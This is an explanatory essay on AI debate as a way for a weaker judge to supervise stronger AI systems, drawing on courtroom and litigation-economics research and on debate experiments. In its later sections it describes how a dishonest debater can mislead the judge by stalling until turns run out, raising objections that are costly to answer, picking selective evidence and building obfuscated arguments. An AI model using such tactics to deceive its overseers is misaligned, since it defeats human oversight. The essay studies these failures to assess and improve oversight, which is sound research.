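# Does AI debate still work when the judge is outmatched? Evidence from courts and from experiments

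## AI debate, its judge, and two ways of being outmatched

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. The AI company OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise future systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Debate works only if the correct side tends to win before a judge who could not have found the answer alone. Courts rely on a similar assumption whenever two lawyers argue in front of a jury, and they have long experience with unevenly matched lawyers and with jurors who struggle to understand the case.

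*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a hypothetical debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge does not know what most of these words mean, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. Eventually they agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. Even a judge who has never heard of a functor can see that this contradicts what she has just accepted, so Bob wins. Alice cannot switch to another lemma because she named this one as the first mistake.

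Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and it should. One debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, and the other debater might not notice. Or the other debater might notice and explain the trick clearly, but the judge might be unable to follow the explanation. These failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

### How a debate runs

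In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Training uses self-play, in which one model plays both sides and gradually learns whatever wins. After training, users can ask the model for its answer and skip the debate.

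In that design the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, because they want to know how often the honest side wins, which requires a debater arguing for a wrong answer. The "honest side" here means the debater arguing for the correct answer, whatever its motives.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction short stories, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater was randomly assigned to defend the correct answer and the other to defend a tempting wrong one. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which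 could be quotations from the story. The software verified that the quotations were genuine.

After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop. The judge's final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who stopped at 50% scored −1, and one who stopped at 90% on the correct answer scored about −0.15. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. The deduction for extra rounds matters because, with unlimited time, the debaters could have quoted the entire story, and the judge would no longer have been at a disadvantage. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, with no deduction for extra rounds.

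### Why anyone would supervise AI this way

The usual way to teach a model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or rank the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate highly. This can work even for tasks that the raters could not do themselves, if they can recognize a good result. For example, most people can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, even though few can do one. The method fails when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the rater to spot, because training then rewards answers that only sound right.

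Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, start from the same difficulty, that people may no longer be able to judge efficiently what AI systems do if those systems match or exceed them across a wide range of tasks. Debate brings in a second, equally capable system to point out the first one's mistakes. The judge then only has to recognise a mistake the second system has pointed out, instead of finding it alone.

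An everyday example shows how much that can help. Asked for the best holiday destination, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer, without thinking about passports. Alice then replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and a judge who stopped at that point would choose Alaska. But Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

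### The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The whole proposal depends on the 2018 paper's claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a model that plays against itself for long enough should find that honesty is the winning strategy, and training will push it toward honesty. Otherwise, the same training will make the model a skilled liar.

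The intuition is that a lie has to fit everything around it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a picture that two debaters can see but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and marks a small rectangle centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the picture shows a dog, says that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. At the end, Alice may reveal a single pixel, which cannot be faked. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win informal games like this. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

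The paper's one formal experiment was much simpler. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image took turns choosing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit declared in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of these games. When the dishonest player did not have to declare a digit in advance, and won whenever the classifier guessed wrong, the honest player won only 74.4%.

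This result is encouraging but limited. The dishonest player could reveal only real pixels, so it could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. Both players also chose their moves with the same search procedure, so only the judge was outmatched. The paper also gives a formal argument from computational theory that ideal debaters could lead a limited judge to correct answers far beyond what the judge could reach alone. It treats neither result as conclusive, leaving as empirical questions whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting and whether people are good enough judges.

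### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Judges' accuracy in debates means little unless we know how accurate they would have been without an opposing debater. The standard comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, in which one expert argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. In their version, a coin toss decides whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads about as much in each round as in a debate. Their judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies.

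Consultancy was designed as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one unreliable expert tries to satisfy one person who cannot check its answers. It is also much like ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. The judge's position gets worse as the model improves, at least when the model may be arguing for the wrong answer. According to earlier work reviewed in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result.

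In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that the coin toss can make consultancy look artificially weak, because real models are not wrong half the time and the toss can force a model to defend an answer it would not endorse. They prefer "open consultancy", in which the model argues for whatever answer it came up with itself. If the model is right nine times in ten, a judge who believes everything it says will be right 90% of the time under open consultancy, but only 50% of the time under the coin toss. So a lead for debate over coin-toss consultancy shows that an opponent protects the judge from a consultant arguing for a wrong answer, but not that debate beats asking a good model.

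### Two gaps, and two kinds of trial

Imagine a robbery trial that depends on whether the defendant was at the scene at nine in the evening. A shop across town has a receipt and a video showing the defendant there at nine, but the defence lawyer has too many cases and never contacts the shop. The well-prepared prosecutor calls an eyewitness who confidently identifies the defendant, and the jury convicts. Any of the jurors could have understood the receipt, but nobody showed it to them. The trial went wrong because of a gap between the debaters, a difference in skill, effort or resources between the two sides.

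In a different kind of trial, both sides have excellent lawyers and each calls a distinguished statistician. The statisticians disagree about how to calculate the odds that a mixed sample includes the defendant's DNA. Each has read the other's report and answers every point. The testimony contains the evidence that would settle the dispute, but the jurors still cannot tell who is right. The two sides are evenly matched, and the problem is the gap between debaters and judge, meaning how far both sides exceed the jurors in ability.

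AI debate needs the debaters to be roughly equal. Irving and colleagues state this explicitly, because a debater who is too strong may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play removes much of this problem, since the same model argues both sides, although going first or second may still give one side an advantage. But debate is meant for a judge who is weaker than the debaters, since a judge who could check the answer unaided would not need it.

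Evidence about unequal legal representation therefore bears directly only on the gap between the debaters. A study that compares similar defendants with stronger and weaker lawyers can show how much the verdict or sentence depends on the advocate, but not what happens when both advocates improve and the jury does not. A dispute between experts is a closer courtroom parallel for that situation, and OpenAI chose it in 2018 when it compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

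Real cases can have both problems, and each can make the other worse. If a weak lawyer forgets to ask a question about DNA statistics, a juror who doesn't understand them will take the silence as agreement, while one who does might notice the omission.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of the gap between AI debaters and human judges today. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. The advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. These experiments measured how much people's views changed, and views can change towards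 the truth. Still, they lend weight to the question, raised in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), of whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Experimenters create this gap in two ways. Some hide information from the judge, as Michael and colleagues did with the stories. Others show the judge everything but choose a less able judge. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own and the judging model 12.5%. Hiding information lets researchers study outmatched judges without waiting for superhuman debaters. But a debater can supply a missing fact by quoting the text, and can't so easily help a judge who is unable to follow the argument. Using a less able judge is therefore the harder test of whether debate will work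 on systems far more capable than their supervisors.

### Defence lawyers, odds and Elo points

Courts are a natural place to study the gap between the debaters because defendants in the same courthouse get very different lawyers. American criminal courts have three main kinds of defense lawyer. Defendants choose and pay retained counsel themselves. Those who cannot afford a lawyer and face a serious charge have a constitutional right to one at public expense, a right the Supreme Court extended to felony cases in state courts in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). That lawyer may be a public defender, a salaried lawyer in an office that does this work full time, or appointed counsel, a private lawyer whom the court assigns and pays for the case. Many places use both.

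The labels do not rank lawyers by skill. A public defender may have too many clients but know every prosecutor and trial judge in the courthouse. Appointed counsel may be a veteran or someone who rarely handles criminal cases, and a flat fee gives either little reason to put in extra hours. Retained counsel range from excellent to incompetent. Defendants who can afford a lawyer also differ from those who can't in ways that affect their cases, so comparing raw conviction rates can be very misleading.

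AI researchers can measure the gap between two players more directly, by letting them compete many times and counting wins. The count is often easier to work with as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A debater who wins 75 debates in 100 has odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Elo points, which come from chess ratings, put odds on a scale where they can be added and subtracted:

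odds of winning = 10^(lead in points ÷ 400)

Two equal players have a lead of zero, so the odds are 1 to 1. A 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or roughly 76 wins in 100. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 wins in 100.

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the honest side won 84% of the time, which is odds of 5.25 to 1 and corresponds to a lead of about 290 points. Since the debaters on both sides came from the same small pool, one could say that arguing for the truth was worth about that much in that setting. If the effects of skill and truth simply added up, a dishonest debater who was 290 points more skilled would win half the time. That assumption is very uncertain, though. Extra skill may be worth more to someone defending the truth than to someone attacking it, or less, and this may depend on the judge.

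## The view that truth keeps its advantage before a weaker judge

People who think AI debate will work expect the honest side to narrow the dispute, as in the debate over the long proof, until the judge doesn't need to be clever to settle it. This should be possible because a false answer to a big question must rest on at least one specific error.

### A million numbers and one look-up

Suppose a ledger lists 1,048,576 payments. Alice says they total 52,000,700. Bob has added up the whole list and knows the total is 52,000,000. The judge can add two numbers and can look up a single payment, but has no time to go through a million of them.

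The rules require Alice to split the list in half and state a total for each half. She says 26,100,000 for the first half and 25,900,700 for the second. The judge adds the two figures and gets 52,000,700, as Alice claimed. If the sum had not matched her total, she would have lost immediately. But because her total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false too. Bob knows that the second half actually adds up to 25,900,000, so he picks that half, and the debate continues on it alone.

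Alice now has to split the remaining 524,288 payments. This time she spreads her error of 700, adding 400 to one part and 300 to the other. That doesn't help her, because Bob can challenge either part. He picks the one with the error of 400, which again halves the disputed list. After 20 halvings a single payment is left, and Alice has to claim that payment number 700,001 was 450. The judge checks the ledger, sees that it was 50, and rules for Bob.

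The procedure also protects an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. If her total is right, she can state the true figure for every part, so whichever parts Bob challenges, the debate ends at a payment she has reported correctly.

The judge has done 20 additions and one look-up instead of more than a million additions. Almost all of that reduction depends on an opponent who knows the list. If the judge chose each half by tossing a coin, Alice could put her whole error into one payment, and the judge would find it once in 1,048,576 attempts.

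Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers. There are about 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits, far too many for any computer to test one by one. In a debate about how many of them are prime, the debaters halve the range 100 times, and then the judge tests one number. The method also works for a long simulation without randomness. Alice states where the system stands halfway through and at the end, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until only a single step is in dispute.

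### From a list to a tree of arguments

Debates in general can be represented as a game tree, a diagram of every course the debate could take, with a new branch for each thing a debater might say. If the debaters had ten options at each of 20 turns, the tree would contain 10^20 complete debates. Fully justifying an answer would require the whole tree, because any point might have a counterpoint somewhere, but the judge sees only one path through it.

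A judge who sees only one path through the possible arguments can still reach the right verdict if both debaters play well. The debater who speaks last can win if at least one available statement leads to a favourable verdict. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier turn, back to the opening, shows which side wins under best play. If it is the honest side, that side has a winning reply to anything its opponent tries. A capable liar will take the most promising path, so losing there is evidence that the other paths would have failed too.

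The board game Go works the same way. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, is good. But a second copy can reply, and the two can play on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score.

Keeping debates short means that debaters may not change their minds. In the holiday example, suppose Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" She would have lost, even if Hawaii was the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule would be unnatural between people who are learning from each other, but they are interested in what happens after training, when both debaters already open with their best argument.

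Debaters also need a way to admit that a question is too big for the debate to settle. Suppose a debate can last at most 100 moves, and Alice says that this is too few to settle the game in question. She then plays to delay the result while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has justified her admission of ignorance, and the judge should reward it.

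Still, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are two-player zero-sum games. The argument from game trees matters only if many other problems can be converted into such games. Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, shows how many can be converted.

### What a limited judge could decide in principle

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of what is feasible. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n, which is not polynomial, is more than 10^30.

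PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since a computer can reuse its memory, it can run for an exponential number of steps. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure. On its own, the procedure can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one debater may make a statement, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether some seating plan keeps every pair of enemies apart. If an opponent may then reply, it can answer questions of the form "is there a proposal to which nobody has a good objection?" Each further statement allows questions with one more layer of proposal or objection. When the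 number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, every PSPACE question has a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal debaters will produce the right answer.

The proof is short because it relies on an older theorem, that any PSPACE question can be rewritten in this form: is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, such that a quick final check succeeds? Alice makes the "there is" moves, Bob makes the "for every" moves, and the judge does the final check. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no.

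This is a strong result, but the mathematician chooses the judge to suit the question, so it does not show that a person would be a suitable judge. Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every PSPACE problem. They conclude that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit which questions debaters can learn to answer truthfully. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, although *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols that let the honest side win with limited computing time.

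### How little the judge has to read

A judge who can decide a debate in principle might still have to read a great deal of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much, using a measure called debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits (single zeros and ones) that a judge must look up, in the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. The length of the transcript doesn't count, so the debaters could write a billion pages and the measure would stay low as long as the judge only had to consult a few characters.

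They proved that the questions debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which the judge needs O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. In other words, the number of bits is at most a constant times the logarithm of n, so doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed amount of reading. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by giving the judge a limited amount of advance help that depends only on the question's length.)

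The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Any computation can be laid out as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, looks up that gate's output and two inputs, and checks the one step. In a circuit of m gates, an address takes log₂(m) bits, so

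bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(m) + 3

In the ledger example, allowing a generous 1,024 gates for each addition gives a circuit of about 2^30 gates. The judge would have to read 33 bits and would no longer do any addition.

For the hardest PSPACE questions, a circuit that computes the answer directly might be so large that even the address of one gate would be too long. The debaters therefore hold an ordinary debate first, then apply cross-examination to the judge's procedure for deciding that debate. This procedure runs in polynomial time, so its circuit is small enough.

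If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most three. For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the minimum as around 20. The number they can guarantee will be enough depends on the size of the judge's circuit. With n² gates, it would be a still tiny 43 bits.

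But these figures measure only how much the judge reads, and a person can read 43 bits without understanding them. Cross-examination also requires both debaters to know the judge's procedure gate by gate. Nobody can write down a human judge's reasoning that way, and a language model's is hardly more transparent. The open problems Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include opaque judges, debaters of limited ability, and whether real language models would show the same pattern.

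### The economists' version

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about courts and lobbying three decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied a decision maker who depends on information from people with a stake in the decision. In their model these people can hide facts but cannot fake them. For instance, Botelho (2001) explains in *Strategic behavior at trial* that a seller can prove a product meets one standard and stay silent about a stricter one it fails.

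A shrewd buyer can deal with this without a second seller, by treating silence about the stricter standard as a sign that the product fails it. That gives every seller whose product passes a reason to say so. A naive buyer will take the report at face value and be misled, but an opponent with the right incentives can protect even the naive buyer.

Suppose the full evidence in a lawsuit supports damages of $60,000. If the trial judge is leaning towards $80,000 because a repair invoice is missing, the defendant gains by producing the invoice. If the judge is leaning towards $40,000, the plaintiff gains by supplying whatever evidence is missing. Whenever the award is wrong, one side has a reason to correct it and the evidence to do so. The judge doesn't have to know which facts exist or suspect anybody's motives.

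This works only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, both sides know the facts and can prove them, and the decision maker would decide correctly after seeing all the facts. Two sellers whose products share a defect may both keep quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision maker. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), Gentzkow and Kamenica studied a wider class of models and found that competition can either increase or reduce the amount of information revealed. AI debate at least guarantees opposed interests, because the game is zero-sum.

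Botelho reports that Froeb and Kobayashi extended the result in 1996 to cases where evidence is costly and the jury starts out biased. In their model, the jury has to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each side pays for its own flips and reports only the ones that help its case. The jury naively treats the reported flips as a random sample, but it still reaches the right answer.

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and heads favours the plaintiff while tails favours the defendant. The plaintiff needs an average of one and a third flips to get a head, and the defendant needs four to get a tail, so favourable evidence costs the plaintiff a third as much. When each side stops because more evidence is no longer worth the money, the plaintiff has reported three heads for every tail the defendant has reported, so the jury sees 75% heads. If the jury began with a bias towards one side,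 the other side would make up the difference with extra evidence.

The same arithmetic shows how the result can fail. If the coin is fair but the plaintiff's flips cost half as much as the defendant's, the plaintiff will report two heads for every tail the defendant reports, and the jury will estimate 67% instead of 50%. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, found that unequal costs can bias the outcome even when the court treats both sides' evidence evenly. If the costs are equal but the jury counts every head twice, both sides report the same amount and the jury again estimates 67%. Farmer and Pecorino (2000) studied this kind of multiplicative bias and found that competition does not remove it and can make it worse. In this example, a gap between the debaters and a flaw in the judge produce the same error, but giving both sides equal resources would remove only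 the error caused by the gap.

Most disputes also involve more than facts that nobody can fake. In *Adversarial decision-making* (2016), the parties compete by offering different interpretations of the evidence, and the decisions favour whichever party has the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias fades as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at identifying the more likely interpretation, but a weak judge may struggle to do so.

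### What the arguments take for granted

All these arguments hold only if the honest side is about as able as its opponent or plays perfectly. Bob could win the ledger debate because he knew the true total of every part. If he instead picked the wrong half 5% of the time, and Alice always kept her error in one half, he would get through all 20 halvings without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Irving and colleagues accept that real systems will only approximate optimal play. They hope that debaters close to the optimum will also be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument."

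The judge must also be reliable on small questions. A judge with a 1% chance of slipping on each of the 20 additions and the final look-up has about an 81% chance of making no slips. That might be tolerable if the slips were random, but a dishonest debater who knows where the judge tends to go wrong can steer the debate there. People also tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a judge might reject a true premise that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE argument that above some threshold of ability the judge stops being the main limit, but the argument does not show where that threshold is.

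Finally, the disputed claim has to break down into smaller claims that settle it, as a total does. Many other conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence at once, and it is less clear that debating one piece will lead to the right answer. Similarly, if Alice claims that a fair coin landed heads 100 times in a row, no single flip looks suspicious, so a debate that narrows to one flip will miss how unlikely the whole run is.

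A dishonest debater may also refuse to make a claim definite enough to break down. In the informal written debates described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) saw dishonest debaters avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers turned to more structured formats. A format can force a debater to commit to a definite claim, but it cannot ensure that the opponent can find the flaw in it. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

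## The view that the stronger advocate wins

People who doubt that truth keeps its advantage can accept the example of the ledger of a million payments and still object that Bob won't always pick the right half. Even if he picks wrong only 2% of the time at each halving, and Alice always keeps her error in one half, his chance of getting through all 20 halvings is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so he loses about a third of debates despite knowing he is right.

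A single mistake is enough for Bob to lose, because Alice then has a true claim to defend and is as safe as an honest debater. Bob's chance of winning is lower in longer debates. In the debate about prime numbers, which takes 100 halvings, the same 2% error rate would give him a 13% chance. To win 95% of the 20-step debates, he could make only about one mistake in 390 choices.

Bob's error rate also depends on how well Alice hides her error. If she hides it well enough to raise his rate from 2% to 4%, his chance of winning drops from 67% to 44%. So the guarantee depends on the honest side's skill relative to its opponent's as well as on the truth.

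### Merits multiplied by effort

Economists who study lawsuits have a simple way to put truth and skill into one formula. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a "litigation success function", which gives the plaintiff's chance of winning from the defendant's true degree of fault and the effort on each side. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write it as

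P = F·X^α ÷ (F·X^α + (1 − F)·Y^α)

F is the defendant's fault, from 0 to 1. X is the plaintiff's effort and Y the defendant's, which one can think of as hours of legal work. The exponent α sets how much difference effort makes. The formula is easier to read as odds:

odds that the plaintiff wins = F/(1 − F) × (X/Y)^α

If both sides make equal efforts, the outcome depends only on the merits. De Mot and Faure (2016) point out in *Third-Party Financing and Litigation Expenditures* that effort alone matters when the case is perfectly balanced, with F equal to one half. A defendant who is entirely in the wrong always loses if the plaintiff makes some effort.

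Suppose F is 0.8, so the merits favour the plaintiff by 4 to 1. If α is 1 and the defendant works four times as hard, the odds are 4 × 1/4, or even. Superior effort has exactly cancelled the merits. The plaintiff's chances for other values are:

| Defendant's effort compared with the plaintiff's | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 times | 74% | 67% | 50% |
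| 4 times | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 times | 56% | 29% | 4% |

Hirshleifer and Osborne define justice as the plaintiff's success matching the defendant's fault. They found that justice depends on how strongly the two sides' effort affects the outcome compared with the defendant's fault. Much of the disagreement about AI debate could be described as a disagreement about how strongly effort affects the outcome compared with the truth.

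Multiplying odds is the same as adding Elo points, so anyone who uses this formula assumes that the advantages from truth and skill add together. If truth gives the honest side odds of 5.25 to 1, as in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, and α is 1, a dishonest debater needs 5.25 times the honest side's effective effort to have an even chance of winning.

Even a judge who weighs the evidence correctly can let the harder-working side win, as De Mot and Miceli (2019) explain in *Litigation and the Product Rule*. In their model, the evidence that a side brings to court equals its effort multiplied by the merits on its side. In the example, the plaintiff brings 1 × 0.8 and the defendant brings 4 × 0.2, so the judge sees equal amounts of evidence even though the merits favor the plaintiff 4 to 1. A judge who knew each side's effort could divide it out and recover that ratio, but the judge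 sees only the evidence.

The outcome is still uncertain because the lawyers can't predict which way the judge leans at the start. If the evidence favours the plaintiff by 2 to 1, the plaintiff will convince any judge who began by giving the claim more than a one-in-three chance. If every starting point from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the plaintiff will convince two judges in three, the same share the formula gives when α is 1. An AI debate can allow both sides the same number of words, but the judge still can't see how much skill went into choosing them.

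### Who can afford more effort

In this model, the merits determine the outcome if both sides have the same amount at stake and pay the same price for effort, because they then choose to spend the same amount. When α is 1, each side spends F × (1 − F) times the sum in dispute. In a $100,000 case, that is $25,000 each if the case is evenly balanced and $16,000 if F is 0.8. De Mot and Faure cite an experiment by Eastman and Viswanath in which people played the two sides of a $100,000 car-accident case and only their spending affected who won. They spent $30,000 on average, which was not statistically different from the predicted $25,000.

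Suppose a customer sues a company for $10,000, but losing would cost the company $40,000 because other customers would sue as well. In the model, the customer's best choice is to spend $2,500 and the company's is to spend $10,000. Even if the merits favour the customer by 4 to 1, each side then has an even chance of winning.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter made a broader version of this point in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974). Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, such as most people getting divorced, from "repeat players", who go often, such as insurance companies. In Galanter's account, the repeat player's advantage comes from the structure of the legal system, so it would exist even if every trial judge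 were fair.

Experience helps repeat players use the rules. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead?*, a research note on Israel's High Court of Justice, adds that repeat players can settle the cases they would probably lose and appeal the ones they would probably win. They can also hire better lawyers and do more research. These settlements make court statistics hard to interpret, because a company that settles every weak case will win most of its trials even with mediocre lawyers.

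The evidence on whether the haves come out ahead is mixed. He and Su (2013), in *Do the “Haves” Come Out Ahead in Shanghai Courts?*, analysed 2,689 decisions and found that stronger parties won more often, and by a large margin. Khan, in *‘To Have and Have Not’*, used historical records from civil district courts and found that repeat players tended to be wealthier, but that outcomes were independent of wealth and depended more on the type of case. Khan describes these courts as effective at enforcing debts, which may partly explain the result, because a debt is often easy to prove. If a signed note puts F at 0.99, the debtor needs 99 times the creditor's effort to reach even odds. Comparing how often rich and poor parties win can't separate the effect of having a better advocate from the effect of having a better case.

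An advantage in court can also grow. In the contest model, a favourite who sees the underdog working harder will work harder too, but an underdog who sees the favourite working harder will cut back, because effort achieves less in a lopsided case. De Mot and Faure find support for this in Shepherd's study of 369 American federal cases, based on a survey from the early 1960s. Defendants retaliated when plaintiffs made what the defendants considered excessive demands for evidence before trial, whereas plaintiffs retreated when defendants did the same. However, this study and the spending experiment are about how litigants use their resources, and neither shows that four times the effort would cancel a 4-to-1 advantage on the merits in front of a real judge.

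Zero-sum scoring and self-play remove some of these inequalities from AI debate, but one position might still be easier to argue than the other. De Mot and Miceli note that a defendant who took proper care can usually produce evidence at a lower cost. If the honest side's evidence costs half as much, a 4-to-1 advantage on the merits becomes 8 to 1. Unequal costs can therefore help, and *In Litigation* (Zhou, 2007) found that a moderate difference may improve access to justice. The hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie is a hope that the honest side has a similar advantage in AI debate. If lying is easier, equally able debaters will produce the wrong result.

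### Whether a bad case has a ceiling

In Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula, enough effort can make almost any case nearly certain to win. Osório and Luppi consider this unrealistic and offer an alternative, in which part of each side's argument is weak and counts for the opponent. In its simplest version, if a share a of the honest side's arguments and a share b of the dishonest side's are sound, then

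honest side's chance = (a·X + (1 − b)·Y) ÷ (X + Y)

where X is now the honest side's effort and Y the dishonest side's. Suppose 95% of the honest side's arguments are sound and 60% of the dishonest side's. The honest side wins 67.5% of the time with equal efforts and 51% when its opponent works four times as hard. Its chance never falls below 40%, however hard the opponent works, because 40% of whatever the opponent argues can be turned against it.

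Supporters of AI debate expect something close to this, since every false statement gives the honest side something to attack. But the honest side benefits automatically from the weak 40% in the formula, while in a debate it has to notice the weak points and explain them to the judge. A much weaker debater may not manage either.

### Running out of time

Kovařík and Carey, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, expect stronger debaters to win even when the situation favours their weaker opponent. They base this on games such as Go and did not test it. They also expect a losing debater to complicate the debate on purpose, as losing Go players do, because the debater has a better chance of winning from a confused position than from a clear one.

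The mathematical results apply to debaters who play perfectly. In the game, the debaters reveal one true fact per turn, and the judge updates correctly on those facts but will hear only a fixed number of them. The wrong side can still win in several ways, even though neither debater can state a falsehood.

One way the dishonest side can win is to wait for the turns to run out. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and each side has eight turns. The honest side shows that eight bolts are sound, while the dishonest side talks about the paint, which is irrelevant. A judge who initially thought each bolt was as likely to be bad as good will now put the chance that the bridge is safe at one in four, even though it is safe and the honest side made no mistakes.

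A dishonest debater can also raise objections that take longer to answer than to make. If each side has 12 turns, and an objection takes one turn to make and three to answer, the dishonest debater can raise 12 objections but the honest one can answer only four.

A short debate can also favour a side with a few strong pieces of evidence over one with many weak ones. Suppose 30 independent facts each favour the truth by 1.5 to 1, and three facts each favour the falsehood by 10 to 1. Together, the 33 facts favour the truth by about 190 to 1. But if each side can present only three facts, the judge will favour the falsehood by almost 300 to 1.

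Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from reliable if its result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order. Some of these problems would go away with more time or a more patient judge. Real debaters can also summarise many facts in a single claim, but this works only if the opponent can't endlessly dispute the summary.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

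Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Suppose Alice wants to prove that a bridge will hold, when in fact it won't. She picks a statement that is as likely to be true as false and that neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can check, such as that a certain enormous number has an even number of prime factors. She then asserts both that the number of prime factors is even and that either it is odd or the bridge will hold. Together these assertions imply that the bridge will hold. Because it won't, exactly one of them is false, but Bob has no idea which.

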